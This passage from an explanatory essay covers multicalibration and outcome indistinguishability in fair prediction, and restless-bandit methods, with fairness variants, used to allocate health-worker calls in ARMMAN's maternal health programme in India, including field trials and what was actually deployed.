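Dwork and colleagues proved that no construction can avoid this growth in general, if a plausible assumption about counting cliques holds. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all connected to one another, and the assumption is that counting cliques of k points in a network of n points takes time that grows like n to a power proportional to k.

The proof divides people into blocks and makes their outcomes the answers to yes-or-no questions about clique counts, with cliques of three in the first block, cliques of four in the next, and so on. A quick test can't count large cliques by itself, but it can query the predictor about slightly smaller ones and combine the answers. If the predictor is reliable on cliques of three, the test can use it to check the outcomes for cliques of four. Each test runs quickly, but a predictor that satisfies them all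 must be able to solve the hardest problem in the series. A second proof needs a weaker assumption (that fast randomized programs can't solve every problem solvable with a modest amount of memory), but it applies to a much smaller ε and to outcomes that are hard to generate.

From this, Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors of risk tools, such as those used in courts, need "oracle access to the algorithm, not simply historical predictions". Oracle access means being able to submit any case and see its score.

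"Outcome Indistinguishability" proves unconditionally that suitable predictors exist at all four levels, and also proves the match with multiaccuracy and multicalibration. Under the assumptions above, it proves that query tests can require far more of a predictor than equally simple tests on past predictions. The advice about courts is an inference, because the outcomes in the proofs are artificial and no theorem shows that an actual risk tool would pass an audit of its past predictions and fail one with queries.

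The inference is still reasonable, and it has support outside the theorem. An auditor with query access can change one detail of a file and see whether the score changes. The auditor can also compare the scores of two people whom a similarity metric places close together, even if only one of them appears in the records. An auditor with the code can do the same by running the program. Running the code is a better reason to ask for it than reading it, from which Dwork and Minow expect little.

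A predictor can pass even the strictest audit and still be wrong. Suppose half of patients are certain to survive and half to die, but no efficient test can tell them apart. A prediction of 0.5 for everyone then passes, although it is wrong for every patient. A new laboratory measurement might separate the two halves, and the predictor would then fail. Dwork and colleagues show that the correction process can resume from the old predictor when richer data arrive, and that such data can lead to substantial improvements only a limited number of times.

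### Results on real data

The theory guarantees a multicalibrated predictor, but ordinary training may already produce one. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine tabular, image and text datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They compared the worst group's calibration error with and without multicalibration post-processing.

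The extra step did not improve simple neural networks on tabular data such as income and credit records, but it did help large image and language models, and models that were poorly calibrated to begin with. Sometimes Platt scaling, an older method that fits one curve to all the scores and ignores groups, did nearly as well with a fraction of the computation. The multicalibration algorithms were also very sensitive to their settings and could overfit. A lender with a well-trained model and a short list of groups should therefore measure the errors before deciding whether to correct them.

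Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, report the largest deployment so far, at Meta. They say industry has been slow to adopt the method because engineers had to list the groups by hand, and the algorithms were slow and could make predictions worse. MCGrad needs only a list of features. It trains a series of small decision trees that take the current score as an input, so they can find regions where the score is off. It repeats this until the error on held-out data stops falling.

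In live tests on 27 models, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24. The tests measured predictive performance, so they are evidence that multicalibration is good for business but don't show that Meta's users were treated more fairly. On 120 other models, overall calibration error fell for 86%, but it rose by at least 7.6% for the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues investigated some of the bad results and traced most of those to engineers' mistakes in setting up the training and test data.

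They measured errors in groups directly on 11 public datasets. Across a very large set of groups, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by 56% on average, against 1.4% for the original algorithm. On the short lists of groups that Hansen's team had used, MCGrad reduced it by 54% and the original algorithm by 36%, even though only the original algorithm received the lists. The two studies are compatible because this one started from logistic regression, a simple method that leaves more to correct than the neural networks Hansen and colleagues found to be nearly multicalibrated already.

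### How much data multicalibration needs

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reaching an average calibration error of ε in every group takes about ε⁻³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no method can do better in the worst case. Calibration for the whole population takes about ε⁻². Halving the error therefore requires eight times the data when every group must be calibrated, compared with four times for the population as a whole. The known bound for the original algorithm was ε⁻⁷, which means 128 times the data. The gap between ε⁻³ and ε⁻² appears only if the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks, because with a small fixed list of groups, one can split people by every combination of memberships and take the average in each.

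The methods that first reached ε⁻³ produced randomized predictors, so two identical people could get different scores. Individual fairness needs randomness to make decisions change gradually, but randomness is harder to justify in a prediction, and it complicates audits. It can also conceal ignorance. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of people, one that never has the outcome and one that always does. A predictor gives the first type 1/3 two times out of three and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second type. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but it would not be if it gave each type a fixed score of 1/3 or 2/3. Noarov and Roth found a method that reaches ε⁻³ without randomness in its predictions. It estimates a range for each kind of person, which narrows as that kind appears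 more often in the data, and keeps the predictions near that range.

*Calibrated multiaccuracy* is a weaker guarantee that needs fewer examples. It requires calibration overall and correct averages in each group, which is enough for many uses of multicalibration. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, showed that it takes about ε^(−5/2) examples when the number of groups is moderate. Randomness does save data here, since deterministic predictors need about ε^(−8/3).

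Forecasters face a similar limit when they must predict outcomes one at a time without assuming anything about how those outcomes arise. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the total error over T predictions must grow at least about as fast as T^(2/3), a rate that existing algorithms achieve. Ignoring constants, that is an average error of about 0.01 per prediction over a million predictions. With plain calibration, the total error can grow slightly more slowly.

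The same ideas have been useful in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, observed that multiaccuracy is identical to a condition in a 2009 theorem, which says that any function, however complex, has a simple stand-in that a given family of tests can't distinguish from it. Multicalibration gives a stronger stand-in, which they used to strengthen several classic results, including one on finding the inputs where a function is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, built on the code-access level of outcome indistinguishability to construct stand-ins that even tests much larger than the stand-ins can't distinguish from the original function.

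### Accurate predictions from unfair data

Multicalibration measures a predictor against recorded outcomes, so it can't correct unfairness in the records. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this, and call correcting such unfairness the most important part of a theory of fairness that their work leaves out. They address only discrimination that arises while an algorithm learns from data. If past discrimination has lowered a community's salaries, its members may really be less likely to repay loans, and a multicalibrated predictor will reflect this accurately. If police arrest one group more often than another for the same conduct, a predictor of arrests can be accurate for every group and still misrepresent who commits crimes.

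The theory also assumes a random sample of everyone the predictor will score, which a bank lacks because it has no repayment records for the people it refused.

The guarantee also depends on the choice of groups. Hansen and colleagues point out that nearly any imperfect predictor fails for some group, such as the people it got wrong, so it makes no sense to demand calibration for every conceivable set. Covering all combinations of recorded attributes removes much of the lender's choice and protects groups that nobody thought to name, but someone still decides which attributes to record. If the lender in the opening example had no data on the trait that distinguishes the 200 good borrowers, a score of 0.3 for all 1,000 would be multicalibrated. Only an auditor with other information about the same people could discover the error.

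Dwork's hope of predicting people's chances in a fairer world conflicts with this approach. A predictor that succeeded would produce simulated outcomes that a good test could distinguish from the recorded ones. It would therefore fail outcome indistinguishability, and an auditor would need another standard for judging it.

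## Sharing scarce health resources fairly

Even with accurate predictions, a programme that can't help everyone must still decide whom to help. Milind Tambe's group worked on this problem with ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit whose mMitra programme sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and about 22% drop out within three months. Health workers therefore phone some of the women to encourage them to keep listening and sort out problems such as inconvenient message times. *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that staff could make 1,000 calls a week, while about 20,000 women joined each month.

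### Choosing whom to call

Tambe's group models the choice as a *restless bandit*, in which a planner with a limited budget chooses whom to help each round while everyone's condition keeps changing. A woman is engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The model gives each woman four probabilities of being engaged next week, one for each combination of whether she is engaged now and whether she receives a call. The planner tries to maximize the total number of engaged weeks.

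Finding the best plan exactly is impractical for thousands of people, because the planner would have to consider every combination of their states. Most researchers instead use the *Whittle index*, which Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. If someone paid the planner not to call a woman this week, her index would be the payment that made calling her and not calling her equally good for the planner. The planner computes each woman's index separately and calls the women with the highest indices.

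Suppose two women have stopped listening. A call would raise the first woman's chance of listening next week from 10% to 40%, and the second's from 50% to 90%. If later weeks count fully and calls do nothing for women who are already listening, the planner should call the first woman, although a planner who looked only one week ahead would call the second. Without further calls, the first woman continues listening from one week to the next with probability 0.9, and resumes with probability 0.1 if she has stopped. The effect of calling her therefore shrinks by only a fifth each week and adds up to 0.3 + 0.24 + 0.192 + … = 1.5 weeks of listening, which is her index. The second woman, without further calls, has an even chance of listening in every later week, whatever she did the week before, so calling her gains only 0.4 of a week, and her index is 0.4.

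In practice nobody knows the four probabilities, and a woman who has just enrolled has no listening record. For the first field study, Mate, Madaan and colleagues sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters according to how their listening changed without calls (*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2021). A model then assigned each new participant to a cluster using details such as her age, education and income. If these predictions are miscalibrated for some group of women, its members may get too few or too many calls.

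### The field study

Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups and followed them for seven weeks from April 26, 2021. In the first group, women got a call only if they asked for one. In the second, staff also called women in the order they had enrolled (round robin). In the third, staff called the women with the highest Whittle indices. The second and third groups each received about 225 extra calls a week, enough to reach 20% of their members.

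Listening declined in all three groups. Each week the researchers compared the number of engaged women with the number at the start, then added up the weekly shortfalls. The total was 1,944 without extra calls, 1,843 with round robin and 1,322 with the Whittle index. The index reduced the loss by 32.0% compared with no extra calls (p = 0.044) and by 28.3% compared with round robin (p = 0.098). Mate and colleagues treat both results as statistically significant, but the second misses the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence that the index beats round robin is weaker than the evidence that it beats no extra calls.

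In the first week, the algorithm chose only women who had stopped listening, all from four clusters in which a call was likely to work, while round robin reached 20 clusters. By the seventh week, 31.2% of the non-listeners that the algorithm had chosen in week one were engaged again, compared with 13.7% under round robin.

### How ranking can leave a group with nothing

The same selectivity can exclude people who would benefit almost as much. Suppose 300 women in one district each have an index of 0.30, 300 in another each have 0.29, and the budget covers 200 calls. The first district gets all 200 calls. If it has at least 200 such women every week, the second district never gets a call.

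Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrate the problem with a diabetes programme that has only a few blood sugar monitors to lend. One group of patients is good with technology and improves quickly. A second group needs the monitors for about twice as long, and a third improves with or without them. Maximizing total improvement would send the monitors to the first group and widen the gap between it and the second. Dividing the monitors equally would waste some on the third group. Killian and colleagues aim for balanced outcomes, which they call equity, even if that requires unequal help.

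Their method first divides the budget among predefined groups, then uses the Whittle index to choose people within each group. They tried two objectives for dividing the budget. *Maximin reward* makes the worst-off group's outcome as good as possible. *Nash welfare* is the product of the groups' outcomes, and maximizing it favors both a high total and balance between groups.

Their example has a budget of two units. Receiving b units gives group 1 an outcome of 2b + 1 and group 2 an outcome of 4(b + 1).

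| Units for groups 1 and 2 | Outcomes | Total | Product | Worst outcome | Best by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1 and 12 | 13 | 12 | 1 | Maximum total |
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 | 24 | 3 | Nash welfare |
| 2 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 9 | 20 | 4 | Maximin reward |

A *water-filling* algorithm finds the maximin answer by giving each unit to whichever group is currently worst off. The groups start at 1 and 4. The first unit raises group 1 from 1 to 3, which is still below 4, so group 1 also gets the second unit.

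For Nash welfare, the algorithm gives each unit to the group whose outcome would grow by the largest proportion. The first unit would triple group 1's outcome but double group 2's, so it goes to group 1. The second unit would increase group 1's outcome by 67%, from 3 to 5, but would still double group 2's, so it goes to group 2.

Maximin can spend almost the whole budget on a group that hardly responds to help. Nash welfare avoids this but favours small groups. Suppose one group has 10 members and another has 100, and each person's outcome is 1 without help and 2 with it. Helping one person raises the small group's total by 10% and the large group's by 1%. With enough units to help 11 people, the algorithm would help all 10 people in the small group and one in the large group. Dividing each total by the size of its group wouldn't change this, because the percentage gains would stay the same.

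Killian and colleagues correct this by copying randomly chosen members of the small group until both groups have 100. The algorithm now splits the budget evenly, and the last step scales each share back to the group's real size. One person in the small group and 10 in the large group get help, a tenth of each group. The correction relies on a conjecture that a group C times as large, with C times the budget, achieves about C times as much. They found experimental support for the conjecture but did not prove it.

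The algorithms also use approximate outcomes, because exact ones are too hard to compute. Killian and colleagues proved that the error is below (N − b)H for N people, b interventions per round and H rounds. With 100 people, 20 interventions per round and 20 rounds, this guarantees only that the error is below 1,600, when the highest possible total is 2,000. The evidence for the method therefore comes mostly from simulations.

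### Simulated results and unknown behaviour

Killian and colleagues simulated three settings and measured balance with the Gini index, which is 0 when all groups have the same average outcome. They report outcomes 3 to 5 times more balanced than under the ordinary Whittle index, with little loss in the total. In the diabetes setting, which uses public data on six groups defined by age and sex, they found policies that were 3 times more balanced and kept 90% of the maximum efficiency gains.

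Individual results varied more widely. In an artificial population with a moderate budget, maximin was 20 times more balanced and the corrected Nash method 10 times, with almost no drop in the total. With a larger budget, maximin wasted help on two groups that barely responded. In the maternal health setting, both methods made results two to four times more balanced, and the total fell by at most 15%.

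The simulations assume that the planner knows how everyone will respond. Verily, the health company that worked on the study, describes it as a simulation exercise whose results need to be confirmed in the real world.

*Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits* (Verma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that people's behaviour is known. Its method learns people's transition probabilities and the groups' budgets together. It uses *decision-focused learning*, which trains a model to produce good allocations, whereas ordinary training aims for accurate predictions. On synthetic data and real public health data, they found that the method greatly improved equity with little loss of total benefit.

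Decision-focused learning without the fairness component has also worked in the field. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 9,000 women in three equal groups. Calls chosen by decision-focused learning reduced the loss of engagement by 31% compared with no calls, while calls chosen with an ordinary prediction model reduced it by 10%. Nobody has yet run a comparable trial of the fair version.

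### What group budgets miss

Someone still has to define the groups, and the available data limit the choice. ARMMAN does not record caste or religion, according to *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used education and income as signs of disadvantage when they tested for fairness. No algorithm can directly balance outcomes between castes without data on caste.

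Balance between groups can also hide unfairness within them. The Whittle index still determines who gets help in each group, so a poor district could receive its full share of calls while all of them went to its better-educated women. The district's average would rise and the Gini index would improve. If two similar women had indices of 0.30 and 0.29, the first could be guaranteed a call while the second got none, which would violate individual fairness.

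Smaller groups would reduce the problem, but the method puts each person in exactly one group, so protecting women who are both young and poor requires a separate group for them. Multicalibration can cover millions of overlapping groups because a correct prediction for one person doesn't use up a limited resource. Calls are limited, so calling one woman means another doesn't get a call.

### Equal outcomes or a guaranteed chance

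Other researchers guarantee help to individuals instead of balancing outcomes between groups. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, give everyone a minimum probability of help and maximize the total benefit while keeping to that minimum. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, also build fairness constraints into the allocation. Another version guarantees everyone a turn within a fixed period. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) attributes this version to Prins and colleagues.

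Such a guarantee might have to be small, based on ARMMAN's 2023 figures. A thousand calls a week is about 4,300 a month, so a lottery among 20,000 new women would give each about a 22% chance of one call. If the programme reserved half its calls for the lottery and assigned the rest by index, the guaranteed chance would be about 11%.

This kind of guarantee doesn't require dividing people into groups, and it protects people whose response the model has underestimated. Random calls would also provide data about women the ranking never selects.

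Killian and colleagues object that an equal chance of help does not produce equal results, since some help goes to people who would have done well anyway. The field study suggests that equal chances could make the calls much less effective, because round robin prevented 101 losses of engagement and the Whittle index prevented 622 with the same number of calls. A partial lottery would reduce the benefit by less than this comparison implies if it replaced only the lowest-ranked calls, which achieve the least.

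In *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Singh, Tambe and Taneja (2024) try to make the women who receive calls resemble the whole enrolled population, using an algorithm that penalizes differences between the two groups. Initial results on real maternal health data suggest that this could improve fairness without making the allocation worse. The aim is close to statistical parity and has the same weaknesses.

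### Better predictions or more help

A programme with extra money could improve its predictions or hire more staff. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) compare these options in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, a study that CRCS supported. They consider an agency that wants to find the worst-off members of a population but can screen only a limited number of people. They measure success by the share of the worst-off whom the agency screens.

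Their *prediction-access ratio* divides the benefit of a small increase in capacity by the benefit of an equal increase in R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictor explains. In a simple statistical model, the ratio is at least 1 if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is 3% to 50% of the population, and the agency can screen no more people than the target group contains. Improving prediction helps more than adding capacity when the predictor explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and capacity matches need. The ratio does not include costs, so if it is 2, extra capacity is the better investment unless it costs more than twice as much as the equal increase in R².

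Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then used records on 274,515 German jobseekers, in which about 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. Their predictor of spell length had an R² of 0.15. Screening the 10% of cases with the longest predicted spells would catch 28% of the spells that lasted more than a year, and screening 25% would catch 56%. Even a perfect predictor could catch no more than two thirds by screening 10%. Replacing their predictor with a decision tree that fits on a sheet of paper reduced the share caught by only 1% to 8%.

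These results don't transfer directly to ARMMAN, which is looking for women who will respond to a call, and those women may not be the worst-off. Round robin prevented about a sixth as many losses as the Whittle index while calling 20% of its group. If its effect grew in proportion to the number of calls, it would need more than one call per woman to match the Whittle index. The estimate for round robin is very uncertain (p = 0.74 against no extra calls), but it suggests that some prediction was worth having. The comparison doesn't show whether ARMMAN should pay to refine its predictions further.

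Targeting whole places instead of individuals may also be enough. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (2024) compares individual predictions with simple statistics about units such as neighbourhoods, schools or hospitals. In its model, individual predictions do better only when inequality between the units is low and the budget is high. If a programme can make only a few calls and its districts differ widely, choosing districts might work as well as choosing individuals.

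### What the system did in use

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that a system should be judged by its effects in practice. By that standard, balanced outcomes in a simulation matter little, and more listening is valuable only if it improves women's lives.

*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of calls on women's use of calcium and iron supplements in a randomized trial with 34,453 women. In the first two of three cohorts, 30.6% of the women who received calls were still taking calcium after delivery, compared with 24.4% of similar women in the control group (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). The third cohort, which already listened more, showed no significant difference.

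The evidence for better health behaviour is modest. Of the 22 survey questions that Dasgupta and colleagues compared, only two had p-values below 0.05, and chance would produce about one. One of these two questions was about the baby's birth weight, and the survey counted 2.5 or more as the correct answer. About 99% of both groups said they knew the weight, so the better scores might reflect heavier babies more than better knowledge. The comparison also left out women who had not answered the health worker's call, but did not exclude similar women from the control group. Women who answer may be more attentive to their health with or without the call.

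SAHELI, the system that chose the calls, ran from April 2022 until the project ended in summer 2025 and served more than 350,000 mothers. In *Decisions and Deployment*, Verma and colleagues write that it ranked women by the Whittle index, and they mention no group budgets, fairness penalty or guaranteed minimum chance of a call. The fairness methods from Tambe's group therefore appear not to have been deployed. SAHELI did limit each woman to one call, because ARMMAN discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening didn't change. This spread the calls more widely, although fairness was not the stated reason.

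Tambe's more recent work extends the approach. *Learning to Call* (Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues, 2025) reports a field trial of an algorithm that chooses when to send messages. Verma and colleagues also mention work on maternal care in Uganda and on language models that let health staff adjust a restless bandit's priorities. Staff could use such a tool to favour a group that the ranking neglects, but only if they knew which group that was. ARMMAN has also turned to other uses of AI. Its *Q3 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2026) describes a chatbot that helps health workers manage high-risk pregnancies.

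Fairness methods seem to be rare elsewhere in public health too. In *From Awareness to Action*, Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab (2026) surveyed 73 researchers at Dutch institutions who use machine learning in the field. Few formally assessed fairness, corrected for unfairness or monitored it afterwards, and about 70% had little or no opportunity for training. The sample is too small and informal to give reliable national rates. But the Netherlands has advanced data systems and an active debate about AI governance, so conditions there are better than in many countries.
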